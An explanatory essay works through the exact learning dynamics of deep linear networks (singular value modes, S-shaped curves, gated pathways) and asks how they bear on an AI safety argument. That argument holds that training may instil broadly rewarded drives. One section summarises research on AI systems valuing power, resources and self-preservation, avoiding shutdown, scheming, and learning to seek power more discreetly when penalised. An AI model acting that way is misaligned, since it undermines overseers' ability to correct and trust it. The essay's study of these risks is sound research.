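# Why deep linear networks learn broadly shared structure first, and how far the result carries

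## Linear networks, singular values and the claim under study

A deep linear network is an artificial neural network that multiplies its input by two or more matrices of adjustable numbers in sequence, with no other operation in between. Networks in practical use put a nonlinear step between the multiplications. Without it, a network is too weak for most real tasks, but its training becomes simple enough to solve with pencil and paper. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, found formulas for the whole course of learning from certain starting points. The formulas imply that the network learns strong patterns in its training data before weak ones, and in many data sets the strong patterns are those that many items share.

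A similar idea in AI safety concerns behavior. A system that learns from reward on thousands of different tasks may first acquire the tendencies that earn reward on most of them, such as gathering information or holding on to resources, and its developers may not want it to pursue these things for their own sake. Whether the theory of linear networks supports this worry at all depends on how far the result carries over to nonlinear networks and to learning from reward.

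### How a linear network learns

A weight matrix is a table with one number for each pair of input and output. The number sets how strongly that input raises or lowers that output. A linear network with a single matrix W turns a list of inputs x into the prediction ŷ = Wx. A linear network with one hidden layer has two matrices, and its prediction is ŷ = W₂W₁x.

The network is trained to reduce the squared error, which is the sum of the squared differences between the predicted and correct numbers over all outputs and training items. Gradient descent lowers this error in steps. At each step, it computes how the error would change if each weight increased slightly, then adjusts every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. In the limit of very small steps, called gradient flow, the weights follow a smooth curve described by a differential equation. The exact results hold in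 this limit.

The product W₂W₁ is itself just a matrix. Whatever two layers compute, one layer could compute as well, and the map from input to output stays linear: doubling the input doubles the output. Depth therefore adds nothing to what the network can represent. It does change how the network gets there, as the smallest possible case shows. Let there be one input, one hidden unit and one output, and let the correct output for an input of 1 be s. With half the squared error as the loss, gradient flow gives

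dw₁/dt = w₂(s − w₁w₂)  and  dw₂/dt = w₁(s − w₁w₂),

whereas a network with a single weight w follows dw/dt = s − w. The single weight moves fastest at the start, when the error is largest. In the two-layer network each weight's speed has the other weight as a factor, so while both are small almost nothing happens. Take s = 1 and start both weights at 0.01. Their product is 0.0001 and grows at a rate of about 0.0002, while a single weight starting from 0.0001 grows at a rate of almost 1. As the two weights grow they speed each other up, and the slow start gives way to a rapid rise. If both are exactly zero they never move at all, although moving them together would lower the error. Such a point is a saddle.

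With full matrices in place of single numbers, the equations contain products of up to three weights, so in this sense a linear network trains nonlinearly. Saxe, in *Précis of Deep linear neural networks*, gives this as the reason for studying such networks. Neural network models had usually combined depth with nonlinearity, and linear networks let researchers study the effect of depth alone.

### Four items and seven features

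Saxe's standard example is a small dataset of living things and their features. The version below has four items and seven features, with a 1 wherever an item has the feature.

| | Canary | Salmon | Oak | Rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grow | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Move | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Roots | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Fly | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Swim | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Bark | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Petals | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

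The network takes an item as input, coded as a 1 in that item's slot and 0 elsewhere, and must output the item's column of features.

The singular value decomposition breaks any such table F into simpler tables, called modes, that add up to F exactly. Each mode has an item pattern v (one number per item), a feature pattern u (one number per feature) and a singular value s, which is the mode's strength. Both patterns have length 1, and the patterns of different modes are perpendicular. A mode's contribution to each cell is s times the entry of u for that cell's feature times the entry of v for that cell's item.

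For this data set the decomposition is easy to find by hand. Count the features that each pair of items has in common. The canary has three features, shares two with the salmon (grow and move) and shares one with each plant (grow). The full table of counts is

3 2 1 1
2 3 1 1
1 1 3 2
1 1 2 3

The item patterns are the lists of numbers that multiplication by this table only rescales, and each scale factor is the square of the pattern's singular value. Multiplying the table by (1, 1, 1, 1) gives 3 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 7 in every place, so the first singular value is √7. Multiplying it by (1, 1, −1, −1) rescales that pattern by 3 + 2 − 1 − 1 = 3, so the second is √3. The table leaves (1, −1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, −1) unchanged, so each has a singular value of 1.

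| Mode | Item pattern, before scaling to length 1 | Main features | Singular value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All living things | (1, 1, 1, 1) | grow | √7 ≈ 2.65 |
| Animal or plant | (1, 1, −1, −1) | move against roots | √3 ≈ 1.73 |
| Bird or fish | (1, −1, 0, 0) | fly against swim | 1 |
| Tree or flower | (0, 0, 1, −1) | bark against petals | 1 |

The last two modes have equal strength, so other mixtures of them would work equally well, but this is the choice with a natural interpretation.

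The value in each cell is the sum of the four modes' contributions. For "canary, fly", the first mode contributes ¼, the second ¼, the third ½ and the fourth nothing, for a total of 1. For "salmon, fly", the third contribution changes sign, so the total is 0. A network with only the first two modes would give both the canary and the salmon a score of ½ for flying.

In the exact theory, the input-output correlation matrix drives learning. This matrix is the average over the training data of the output times the input transposed. When training presents the four items equally often, it equals F divided by 4, and its singular values are √7/4, √3/4, 1/4 and 1/4. From small starting weights, a deep linear network learns the modes in decreasing order of singular value. In 2013, Saxe and colleagues used a sum instead of an average, which gives F itself. This changes the units of time but not the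 order of the modes.

### Shared, frequent, simple, useful

Here, a mode is shared when its item pattern covers many items. "All living things" and "animal or plant" each cover four items, and the other two modes cover two each. A mode's strength is a separate property, given by its singular value, but more widely shared modes are often stronger. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, generated artificial data by passing features down an evolutionary tree, with a small chance of mutation on each branch, and derived that broader distinctions had larger singular values.

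But strength also depends on how many features a pattern carries. If a group of items has a set of features in common and there is nothing else in the table, the singular value is the square root of the number of items times the number of features. Sixteen items with one common feature make a mode of strength 4, and so do two items with eight. Saxe and colleagues found the same trade-off for categories buried in noise. There, how well a network recovers a category depends on its coherence,

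C = SNR × KₒK_f / √(NₒN_f),

where the category has Kₒ of the Nₒ items and K_f of the N_f features, and SNR measures how far the category's features stand out from the background. At C = 1 or below, the network does not learn the category at all. With an SNR of 1, a category of 40 items and 40 features just clears the bar in a world of 1,000 items and 1,600 features. They also built hierarchies in which the middle or lowest level had the strongest modes, by making the categories at that level very unlike each other. So "shared patterns come first" combines a theorem about networks with an assumption about data, and the assumption can fail.

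Three other words tend to stand in for "shared", and each means something else.

"Frequent" means that training presents an item often. Suppose the canary made up 70 percent of presentations and the other three items 10 percent each. The item pattern of the correlation matrix's strongest mode would then lie almost entirely on the canary, although the canary would have no more in common with the other items than before. Psychologists face the same confusion when they ask why people name a thing "bird" more readily than "animal" or "robin". Saxe and colleagues note that frequent naming may contribute, but people often learn the middle level first even in experiments that tightly control frequency.

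Whether something is simple depends on the measure. By matrix rank, one natural measure, the four modes above are equally simple, since each is a single feature pattern times a single item pattern. In debates about what AI systems will want, "simple" usually describes the goal in isolation, but a goal that is simple to state may still need complex machinery to act on.

A tendency is "useful" if it helps to earn reward, regardless of how many tasks share it. A habit of restating each question before answering it can cover every task and still be useless, and another tendency can matter enormously on only one task. Training can also strengthen tendencies that were not useful. Actor-critic methods in reinforcement learning use a second estimate, of how promising each situation is, and strengthen an action when it leads to a situation with a higher estimate. *RL training processes create actors,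 not graders* remarks that an action can therefore gain strength across many situations without ever having helped to bring in reward.

### The argument about broadly rewarded tendencies

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, 2022) states the safety argument most directly. Ngo considers a policy (the part of a trained system that chooses actions) after reinforcement learning on a wide range of tasks. The policy's goals are the outcomes it consistently represents as valuable, and the goals that training reinforced across many environments will probably generalize best to new situations. Some of these are goals the developers meant to reward, such as obedience and honesty. Others, such as producing answers that merely sound plausible, come from constant features of the supervision. Curiosity, making money and empowerment (roughly, the capacity to influence what happens)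 are also reinforced because they are useful almost everywhere. A later version of the paper adds that many real tasks require resources, so training could consistently reinforce acquiring them. In a footnote, Ngo raises the possibility that goals learned early remain strongly motivating later, as curiosity and territoriality have in humans.

In an earlier post, *Distinguishing claims about training vs deployment*, Ngo made the bolder prediction that agents trained in rich enough environments on hard enough objectives will come to value self-preservation, knowledge, resources and power as ends in themselves. The agents need not work out that these things are useful, because agents with such goals score better and so the training algorithm builds the goals in. The step from "most reinforced" to "first learned" needs a further premise, that a tendency reinforced by every task outgrows one reinforced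 by a single task. One can prove something of that kind for deep linear networks.

The argument does not by itself favor bad tendencies over good ones. Following instructions also helps on nearly every task, and Ngo cites the language model InstructGPT, which learned to follow instructions in English and then followed them in French too. Ngo also gives two limits on the earlier prediction. Training environments differ from the real world, so an agent that never had the chance to improve itself in training would not come to value self-improvement as an end. The training algorithm also searches locally, so it will rarely teach habits that are hard to find by chance, such as tampering with the reward.

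A more basic doubt is whether training produces broad tendencies at all. This question is central to shard theory, a view of alignment that compares AI training with human learning within a lifetime. In a 2023 interview on AXRP, the shard theory researcher Quintin Pope discussed whether advanced AI will coherently pursue one objective or have a jumble of desires that particular contexts activate. If the second picture is closer to the truth, information-gathering might develop as many separate habits, each with its own trigger, and no single habit would be reinforced by every task.

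In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025), Mallen and Shlegeris give reasons to expect general motivations and reasons to expect a patchwork of narrow ones. They expect training to update widely applicable heuristics more than narrow ones, citing language models, which learn general patterns of text and do not just memorize passages. Patchworks of narrow motivations also do badly in unfamiliar environments. But developers may use only a few kinds of reward, such as test cases for code and a fixed scoring model, in which case one motivation for each kind would be enough. They add that, apart from reward, a general motivation may take fewer parameters to cover every context, but habits specific to one context may run faster.

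In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Carlsmith grants that a drive like curiosity might form but asks why it would last. Developers can put the model in situations where following its curiosity earns little reward, see whether it does so anyway, and penalize it if it does. Carlsmith limits this argument to models that are not already performing well because they understand that they are in training. The later version of Ngo's paper offers a reply for power-seeking, which often produces results that supervisors reward. Penalizing the instances they notice could teach a system to seek power more discreetly. Good behavior in training would not settle the matter anyway because, as *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* stresses, identical behavior in training can lead to radically different outcomes afterward, depending on the motive behind it.

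Krakovna and Kramár raise a related worry without making any claim about the order in which networks learn. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023), they assume that an agent learns some goal and that training is equally likely to produce any goal consistent with the rewards. They show that, under these assumptions, the agent is still likely to have incentives to avoid shutdown in new situations. Equal likelihood is a simplification, which a theory of what networks learn first would replace with a definite bias.

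## Exact solutions for the order in which modes are learned

Deep linear networks have a bias whose exact form takes about a page of algebra to derive. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning in deep linear neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) gives the derivation.

### One equation for each mode

Take a network with two weight matrices, W₁ from the input to the hidden layer and W₂ from the hidden layer to the output. Gradient flow on the squared error gives

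τ dW₁/dt = W₂ᵀ(Σ − W₂W₁Σₓ)  and  τ dW₂/dt = (Σ − W₂W₁Σₓ)W₁ᵀ.

Σ is the input-output correlation matrix, Σₓ is the average of the input times its own transpose, and the raised T marks a transpose. Time t counts passes through the training data. The constant τ equals 1/(Pη), where P is the number of items and η is the learning rate, so with four items and a learning rate of 0.01, one τ is 25 passes. The bracketed term is the part of the task that the network still gets wrong. These equations depend on the data only through Σ and Σₓ, so two data sets with the same Σ and Σₓ produce the same course of learning.

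Suppose for now that the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, scaled so that Σₓ is the identity matrix. The example with the canary, salmon, oak and rose meets this condition if each item is coded with a 2 in its own slot instead of a 1. The matrix Σ is then the feature table F divided by 2, and its singular values are √7/2 ≈ 1.32, √3/2 ≈ 0.87, 0.5 and 0.5.

The equations still look forbidding, because every weight affects every other. The singular value decomposition untangles them. Write Σ = USVᵀ, where the columns of U are the feature patterns, the columns of V are the item patterns, and S has the singular values on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Then describe the weights in terms of these patterns, by setting W₁ = RB₁Vᵀ and W₂ = UB₂Rᵀ. R is any rotation of the hidden layer. Substituting gives

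τ dB₁/dt = B₂ᵀ(S − B₂B₁)  and  τ dB₂/dt = (S − B₂B₁)B₁ᵀ.

Saxe and colleagues note that one has to compute the gradient before making the substitution. Gradient descent directly on B₁ and B₂, in arbitrary coordinates, could follow a different path.

Since S is diagonal, B₁ and B₂ stay diagonal if they start that way. Each mode then has just two numbers of its own. Call them c, the strength with which the first layer carries the mode, and d, the strength with which the second layer does. They obey

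τ dc/dt = d(s − cd)  and  τ dd/dt = c(s − cd).

Apart from the constant τ, these are the equations for the smallest possible network, with one input, one hidden unit and one output. A large linear network that starts this way behaves like a set of independent tiny networks, one for each mode. The modes need not correspond to individual hidden units, because R can mix the modes in any proportion.

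What matters for the output is the product a = cd, the strength the mode has reached so far. The product rule gives τ da/dt = (c² + d²)(s − a). The difference c² − d² never changes during training, so if both numbers start small they stay nearly equal as they grow. With c = d, the sum c² + d² is 2a, and

τ da/dt = 2a(s − a).

### The S-shaped curve

One way to solve this equation is to follow the ratio of the learned part of a mode to the unlearned part, a/(s − a). This ratio grows exponentially, at the rate 2s/τ. In every interval of length τ it multiplies by 14 for the strongest mode of the example, by 5.7 for the next and by only 2.7 for the last two. Solving for a, with a₀ as the starting strength, gives

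a(t) = s e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/a₀).

The curve is S-shaped. It stays near zero for a while, climbs steeply and levels off at s. The network has learned half the mode when the ratio reaches 1, which happens at

t_half = (τ/2s) ln(s/a₀ − 1),

a formula that Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Learning hierarchical category structure in deep neural networks*, use to compare the wait with the climb. The climb takes about 2τ/s. Smaller starting weights lengthen the wait but leave the climb as it was, so the transitions look more and more like sudden jumps.

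With a₀ = 0.001, the half-learning times in the example are 2.72τ for "all living things", 3.90τ for "animal or plant" and 6.21τ for the two narrowest modes. At a learning rate of 0.01, these are roughly 68, 98 and 155 passes through the data. With a₀ = 0.000001, the times are 5.3τ, 7.9τ and 13.1τ, and the modes separate more cleanly. The table shows each mode's strength over the course of learning for a₀ = 0.001, as a percentage of its final strength.

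| Time | All living things | Animal or plant | Bird or fish; tree or flower | Output for "salmon, fly" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2τ | 13% | 4% | 1% | 0.03 |
| 3τ | 68% | 17% | 4% | 0.19 |
| 4τ | 97% | 54% | 10% | 0.33 |
| 5τ | 100% | 87% | 23% | 0.35 |
| 6τ | 100% | 97% | 45% | 0.27 |
| 8τ | 100% | 100% | 86% | 0.07 |
| 10τ | 100% | 100% | 98% | 0.01 |

The loss falls in matching steps. Each item has three features, so a network that outputs zeros has a squared error of 3 per item. Fully learning a mode removes s² of that error. The first mode removes 1.75 and the second 0.75, leaving 0.5 for the last two. When the starting weights are very small, the loss stays near each intermediate level for a long time, which produces the plateaus of stagewise learning.

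### Why depth favors strong modes

A network with a single weight matrix obeys a simpler equation. If b is the strength it has reached on a mode, then τ db/dt = s − b, and from a start near zero

b(t) ≈ s(1 − e^(−t/τ)).

The strength s now appears only as an overall multiplier. A strong mode still grows faster in absolute terms because its final strength is larger, but every mode reaches half of its final strength at the same time, about 0.69τ. By 2τ, every mode has reached 86 percent of its final strength.

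The difference comes from the factor a, which is missing from the one-layer equation. While a mode is still weak, the two-layer equation is close to τ da/dt = 2sa, so the mode grows exponentially at a rate proportional to its singular value. If two modes start with equal strength, the ratio between them grows as e^(2(s₁ − s₂)t/τ). By 2τ in the example, the strongest mode is about 24 times as strong as the weakest, although its singular value is only 2.6 times as large.

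The factor a arises because each layer's error signal passes through the other layer. In the one-layer network, each weight connects one item to one feature and changes only when that item is presented, so training on the salmon doesn't affect the outputs for the canary. With a hidden layer, all items share the weights from the hidden layer to the features. Training on the salmon strengthens the output weights for moving, and those stronger weights speed up learning about the canary. Saxe and colleagues say this coupling is why a network with a hidden layer picks up structure common to several items, which a network without one would learn item by item.

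More layers change less than one might expect. Let a network have L weight matrices that all carry a mode with the same strength b, so that a = b^L. Each layer's error signal passes through the other L − 1 layers, so that τ db/dt = b^(L−1)(s − a). The growth of the product is then

τ da/dt = L a^(2−2/L) (s − a).

Setting L = 1 recovers the one-layer equation, L = 2 gives 2a(s − a), and L = 3 gives 3a^(4/3)(s − a). For very deep networks, the factor multiplying (s − a) approaches La². With three or more layers, early growth is faster than exponential but follows a longer initial delay.

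| Weight matrices | s = 1.32 | s = 0.87 | s = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69τ | 0.69τ | 0.69τ |
| 2 | 2.72τ | 3.90τ | 6.21τ |
| 3 | 6.97τ | 10.5τ | 17.8τ |

These half-learning times assume that every mode starts with a product of 0.001. Adding a second matrix creates the order, and adding a third strengthens it slightly. The weakest modes take 2.3 times as long to learn as the strongest with two matrices and 2.6 times as long with three. The rows are a poor measure of absolute speed because the largest learning rate that keeps training stable depends on depth. When Saxe and colleagues trained linear networks of 3 to 100 layers on images of handwritten digits, tuning the learning rate separately for each depth, the learning time leveled off as depth increased.

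*Supplementary Information*, the supplement to Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli's work on semantic development, shows that in the linear theory every layer of a deep network represents every distinction, both broad and fine. The layers differ only in the strength of the representation, which grows from one layer to the next.

### From broad distinctions to fine ones

The hidden layer changes on the same schedule. Along a mode's direction, an item's position in the hidden layer is proportional to √a times the item's entry in the mode's item pattern. At first only the "all living things" mode has any strength, so all four items are in almost the same position. Then the animals move away from the plants, and later each pair splits. Psychologists call this progressive differentiation, and they have long described infants' concepts in a similar way, with animals and plants becoming distinct before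 birds and fish.

For this to hold beyond a hand-made table, broad distinctions must have larger singular values in general, as they do in the evolutionary-tree data. There each feature starts at the root as +1 or −1 and changes sign with a small probability ε on each branch on the way down to the items, which are the leaves. Saxe and colleagues give the singular value for distinctions at level l as

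s_l = √(NP × [Δ_l/M_l + Δ_(l+1)/M_(l+1) + …]),

with the sum running down to the leaves. N is the number of features, P the number of items and M_k the number of branching points at level k. Δ_k is how much more alike two items are when their last common ancestor is at level k and not one level higher. Every term is positive, and moving down a level drops one of them, so the singular values must fall from broad to fine.

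They tested the learning curves on a tree with four items, 10,000 features and ε = 0.1. Two items on the same lower branch then have a similarity of 0.64, and two on different branches have a similarity of 0.41, where 1 means identical. Using sums instead of averages, the formula gives singular values of about 157, 91 and 60. Ten simulations from different random starting weights stayed close to the predicted curves.

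Other kinds of structure have their own modes. For items arranged in a ring, such as places around a lake, the item patterns are waves of different frequencies. If nearby places are more alike than distant ones, the network learns the lowest-frequency waves first. Some features, such as male and female, form modes that span the branches of a hierarchy.

A mode also depends on the whole data set, not just on the items it seems to describe. Saxe and colleagues added a single feature, being brightly colored, to the canary and the rose. The two broadest modes were largely unchanged, but "bird or fish" and "tree or flower" disappeared. Their replacements were a mode that separates bright items from dull ones and a mode that separates the canary and oak from the salmon and rose. The modes that describe the salmon changed even though its own features stayed the same. It is therefore risky to name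 a mode in advance and predict when a network will learn it, since an apparently irrelevant addition to the data can remove the mode.

As progressive differentiation proceeds, the network generalizes new knowledge less broadly. Suppose that partway through training, it learns that the canary has some new property by adjusting only the weights from the hidden layer to a new output unit. It will then attribute the property to other items in proportion to how much their hidden representations overlap with the canary's. At 3τ in the example, the salmon gets the property with a strength of 0.93 and the oak with 0.69, compared with 1 for the canary. These strengths fall to 0.80 and 0.25 at 5τ, and to 0.37 and 0.14 by the end of training. Studies of children have found a similar narrowing with age.

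### The salmon that can fly

Because the network learns the broad modes first, it wrongly gives the salmon a positive score for flying for a time, as the last column of the first table shows. Two of the three contributions to this score are positive, because one living thing in four can fly and the one flier is an animal. The third, from "bird or fish", cancels them but is learned last. The salmon's score peaks at 0.36, at about 4.7τ, when the canary's score for flying is only 0.54.

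In Saxe and colleagues' account, gradual learning produces mistakes that no training example suggested, such as predicting that salmon fly. Children make comparable mistakes, such as believing that worms have bones, and some psychologists have taken these as evidence against any theory in which learning just accumulates associations bit by bit. Gradient descent lowers the total error as fast as it can, but the error on one item's feature can rise while the total falls. Under gradient flow, the total never rises.

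How long such a belief lasts depends on the gap between the modes' singular values. If two neighboring modes have singular values s and s − Δ, with Δ much smaller than s, the network learns the weaker one roughly τΔ ln(s/a₀)/s² after the stronger one. A network with one layer never goes through this stage, because all of its modes grow in proportion. The three contributions therefore cancel throughout training, and each output moves steadily toward its correct value.

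### Earlier and more strongly?

The safety argument depends on broad tendencies forming early, and it is more worrying if they also end up stronger than narrow ones. In the linear theory, forming early does not make a mode stronger in the end. With uncorrelated inputs, every mode ends at its own s, the value that minimizes the error. The strongest mode ends up 2.6 times as strong as the weakest because it is that much stronger in the data, and a one-layer network would reach the same final strengths.

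The imbalance is much greater in the middle of training. At 3τ the strongest mode in the example is 46 times as strong as the weakest. By 6τ the ratio has fallen to about 6, and it then settles toward 2.6. If training stops at 3τ, the network is dominated by what all the items share. Training the same network longer on the same data would remove most of that dominance. Whether a broad tendency looks dominant therefore depends partly on how long training lasts relative to the time needed to learn the narrow ones.

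If the hidden layer has fewer units than there are modes, the imbalance is permanent, because the network cannot hold every mode. Saxe and colleagues, building on earlier work by Baldi and Hornik, show that it ends up with the strongest ones. In the example with four modes, a network with two hidden units has a fixed point for each of the six possible pairs. Five of these are saddles. The stable one holds "all living things" and "animal or plant", and a network that settles there cannot distinguish the canary from the salmon, however long it trains.

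Correlated inputs separate speed from final strength. The equations can still be solved if the input varies along the same item patterns that the task uses. Let λ be the variance of the input along a mode's item pattern. For two layers,

τ da/dt = 2a(s − λa).

Early growth still depends on s, but the final strength is now s/λ. (The published supplement has an extra factor of λ in the speed. It does not follow from the matrix equation from which the supplement starts, and the 2013 appendix does not have it. The final strength is the same either way.)

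In the simplest case, items differ only in how often they appear. Suppose training presents one item 90 percent of the time and another 10 percent, and each has a single feature of its own. The frequent item's mode has s = 0.9 and λ = 0.9, and the rare item's has s = 0.1 and λ = 0.1. Both modes end at a strength of 1, so frequency affects only how fast they are learned. From a starting strength of 0.001, the frequent item's mode reaches half its final strength at 3.8τ, and the rare item's does so at 34.5τ.

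A mode that is learned later can even end up stronger. In an example from Saxe and colleagues, a network receives the two side lengths of a rectangle and is trained to output the difference between them, always scaled to a variance of 1. If the sides vary independently, each with a variance of 1, then s and λ are both 1. If the sides have a correlation of 0.99, the difference between them varies very little, and s falls to 0.1 and λ to 0.01. The half-learning time rises from 3.5τ to 46τ, while the final strength rises from 1 to 10, because the network needs larger weights to produce the same output variance from smaller differences. Ranking modes by the size of their final weights would give the order of learning backward.

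### When the broadest pattern is not the strongest

The results above describe how modes of a given strength are learned, but broad modes are not always the strong ones. For a balanced tree, Saxe and colleagues give a rule for finding the exceptions. To get the singular value of the distinction between two sibling categories, one takes any item in either category, sums its similarity to every member of its own category (including itself), subtracts its total similarity to the members of the other category, and takes the square root.

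Consider eight items in four pairs, with two pairs under each top-level category. Let an item have similarity 1 with itself, 0.8 with its partner, 0.3 with items in the neighboring pair and 0 with items under the other top-level category. The rule gives 1 + 0.8 + 0.3 + 0.3 = 2.4 for the top-level distinction and 1 + 0.8 − 0.3 − 0.3 = 1.2 for the distinction between neighboring pairs. The top-level distinction has the larger singular value, so the network learns it first. If the 0.3 is changed to −0.3, so that neighboring pairs have opposite features, the two values swap and the network learns the middle level first.

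Saxe and colleagues suggest that strong contrasts of this kind could explain why people often learn middle-level names such as "bird" first. They see no conflict between this and progressive differentiation in infants, since naming studies mostly test older people.

The exception requires somewhat odd data. In the eight-item example, subtracting one result from the other shows that the middle level is learned before the top level only if neighboring pairs are less alike than pairs under different top-level categories. Birds would have to resemble fish less than they resemble oaks. Giving each pair many features of its own is not enough, because those features raise within-category similarity equally at both levels. Broad-first learning is therefore quite robust in a balanced tree, but much more fragile without one, because a few items that share many features can then outweigh many items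 that share only one.

A category's coherence C determines whether the network learns the category at all and, if it clears the threshold, how accurately the network recovers it. The earlier example of 40 items and 40 features has C = 1.26. By the formula in Saxe and colleagues, the correlation between the network's item pattern and the true category is then only 0.48. Doubling the signal-to-noise ratio raises it to 0.80. More training on the same data would not help in either case, because noise distorts the data's singular vectors.

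### What the solution assumes

The exact formulas hold under the following conditions.

- The network has no nonlinear step, and each hidden layer has at least as many units as there are modes.
- Training minimizes the squared error on a fixed set of data by gradient descent.
- The steps are small. The learning rate must be far below 1/(s₁P), where s₁ is the largest singular value, or about 0.19 in the four-item example.
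- The inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, or else vary along the same item patterns that the task uses.
- The starting weights are small, and every layer carries a given mode with about the same strength.
- The starting weights line up with the modes, so that B₁ and B₂ are diagonal.

For stronger modes to be learned first, weak modes must also not have a large head start. In the example, one of the weakest modes would tie with the strongest if it began at 0.031 instead of 0.001.

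Some of these conditions can be relaxed. Each presentation can reveal only a random selection of an item's features, since this changes only the size of the average update. Small random initial weights come close enough to meeting the alignment condition, even though nobody knows the modes before training. Where two modes begin with overlapping hidden representations, gradient descent pushes them apart. Saxe and colleagues tested random initialization with 32 items and 1,000 features from a five-level tree. Competition between the modes delayed learning somewhat compared with the formula, but the predicted curves were still a good approximation. A network with a smooth nonlinearity in its hidden units behaved much the same on this task, although they warned that this probably depends on the problem.

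Rabinowitz (2019), in *Meta-learners' learning dynamics are unlike learners'*, repeated the linear experiment with random tasks of two and five dimensions. Training used ordinary stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the gradient from samples, with new random inputs at every step. Strong modes again approached their final values first, and this held across a range of architectures and starting weights.

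Equal strength across layers matters more. If c² − d² is large compared with a, the growth factor c² + d² hardly depends on a, and the network learns its modes at almost the same time, as a single layer would. Large starting weights, gradient noise and other optimizers can also change the order.

The solution describes a network that has learned almost nothing when training begins. In the second part of the experiment, Rabinowitz used an LSTM, a network with a memory that carries information from one example to the next. Rabinowitz first trained it on many different linear problems, until it could learn a new one from a short sequence of examples using its memory, with no further changes to its weights. It then learned nearly all of a new problem's modes at the same time. Learning strong modes before weak ones is thus a property of gradient descent from small weights, and a system that has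 already learned how to learn such problems need not show it.

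## The race between shared and task-specific pathways

The safety argument compares tendencies across many tasks, but the solution for a plain linear network covers a single task, in which modes differ only in strength. *The Neural Race Reduction* (Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen, 2022) extends the solution to networks that perform many tasks. It derives another reason for shared structure to come first, since a weight used by many tasks receives gradient from all of them.

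### Linear networks with switches

A gated deep linear network is a linear network with switches, called gates, on its units and connections. Each training example comes with a list of which gates are on. The parts that are on form an ordinary linear network, but different examples can use different parts, so the network as a whole can compute a nonlinear function.

Suppose a network receives two numbers between −1 and 1, and a cue determines which one it should repeat. Without gates, a linear network learns the weights (½, ½) and outputs the mean of the two numbers whatever the cue. With two pathways, each switched on by a different cue, the weights become (1, 0) in one pathway and (0, 1) in the other, which solves the task.

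The gates enter the training equations in only one place. Learning in a plain linear network depends on the data through Σ and Σₓ. In a gated network, each pathway p has its own input-output correlation matrix,

Σ(p) = average of g_p y xᵀ,

where x is the input, y is the correct output, and g_p is 1 if every gate along the pathway is on and 0 otherwise. The input correlations likewise cover only the examples on which the pathways concerned are on. In the example, the plain network has Σ = (1/6, 1/6), while the two pathways have (1/6, 0) and (0, 1/6). The rest of the theory carries over. If the pathways' matrices have the same singular vectors and the starting weights line up with them, each mode again follows its own small equation.

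The exclusive-or problem shows how much the gates add. Its two inputs are each 1 or −1, and the correct output is 1 if they differ and −1 if they match. Averaged over the four possible input pairs, Σ is zero, so a plain linear network learns nothing. If each pair has its own pathway, every pathway has a singular value of √2/4 and learns the correct output for its pair. Saxe and colleagues also trained an ordinary network of 128 ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. In ten runs from small weights, its loss stayed close to what the formula for the gated network predicts. But they chose the gates to suit the problem, and the theory takes the gates as given.

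### The routing task

Their main example has M input domains and M output domains, each with its own bank of units. An input domain might be photographs or spoken names, and an output domain might be speech or writing. On each trial, an item arrives in one input domain, and the network must give its features in one output domain. Each of the M² routes from an input domain to an output domain counts as a task. The items and features form a small hierarchy like the one with the canary, salmon, oak and rose. The correct mapping from items to features is the same on every route.

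The network has one input matrix for each input domain, one output matrix for each output domain, and a single hidden matrix between them. The gates switch off every input and output matrix except the two that the trial uses, but the hidden matrix is always on.

Suppose training pairs each input domain with K output domains, for KM routes in all, and presents these equally often. Each route is then active on a fraction 1/(KM) of trials. The gradient for a matrix is the sum of the contributions from all pathways through it. An input matrix lies on K routes, so its contributions add up to K/(KM) = 1/M. The hidden matrix lies on all KM routes, so its contributions add up to 1. Let b be the strength with which each input and output matrix carries a mode, h the strength with which the hidden matrix does, and a = hb² their product. With uncorrelated inputs of equal variance,

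τ db/dt = (1/M) hb(s − a)  and  τ dh/dt = b²(s − a).

Saxe and colleagues call this rule pathway counting. Other things being equal, weights on more pathways learn faster. Here, the hidden matrix changes on every trial, while each input matrix changes on only one trial in M. Since Mb² − h² stays constant during training, a network with small starting weights ends up with h about √M times as large as b. In simulations with M = 7, the hidden matrix's singular values were about √7 ≈ 2.6 times as large as those of the other matrices, with the closest match for the strong modes.

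### One shared pathway against a hundred separate ones

The same task can also be wired without any sharing, by giving each route its own chain of three matrices. In between, groups of routes can share a hidden matrix. Let P be the number of tasks that share one (in the formula for τ, P stood for the number of items). If training covers all M² routes, each hidden matrix receives P contributions of 1/M², and each input or output matrix receives √P of them:

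τ db/dt = (√P/M²) hb(s − a)  and  τ dh/dt = (P/M²) b²(s − a).

When M = 10 and P = 1, both coefficients are 1/100. When P = 100, they are 1/10 and 1, so at the start of training the input and output weights grow ten times as fast as with P = 1, and the hidden weights grow a hundred times as fast. The table gives half-learning times for the modes of the four-item example when every matrix starts with a strength of 0.1.

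| Mode | Singular value | Separate pathways (P = 1) | One shared pathway (P = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All living things | 1.32 | 697τ | 29τ |
| Animal or plant | 0.87 | 1,051τ | 43τ |
| Bird or fish; tree or flower | 0.5 | 1,784τ | 73τ |

Sharing makes learning about 24 times as fast. In this example, sharing affects learning time far more than the strength of the mode does, since the weakest modes in the shared pathway take about a tenth as long to learn as the strongest mode in a separate one. Partial sharing gives times in between. For "all living things", learning takes 274τ with P = 4 and 77τ with P = 25.

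A single equation shows where the speed comes from. The quantity √P b² − h² is constant, so from small weights h grows to about P^(1/4) times b. Substituting this gives

τ da/dt = 3 (P^(2/3)/M²) a^(4/3) (s − a),

which is the earlier equation for three weight matrices with its speed multiplied by P^(2/3)/M². For P = 100, the factor P^(2/3) is about 22. The ratio in the table is a little higher because the starting weights do not yet have the proportions that the equation assumes.

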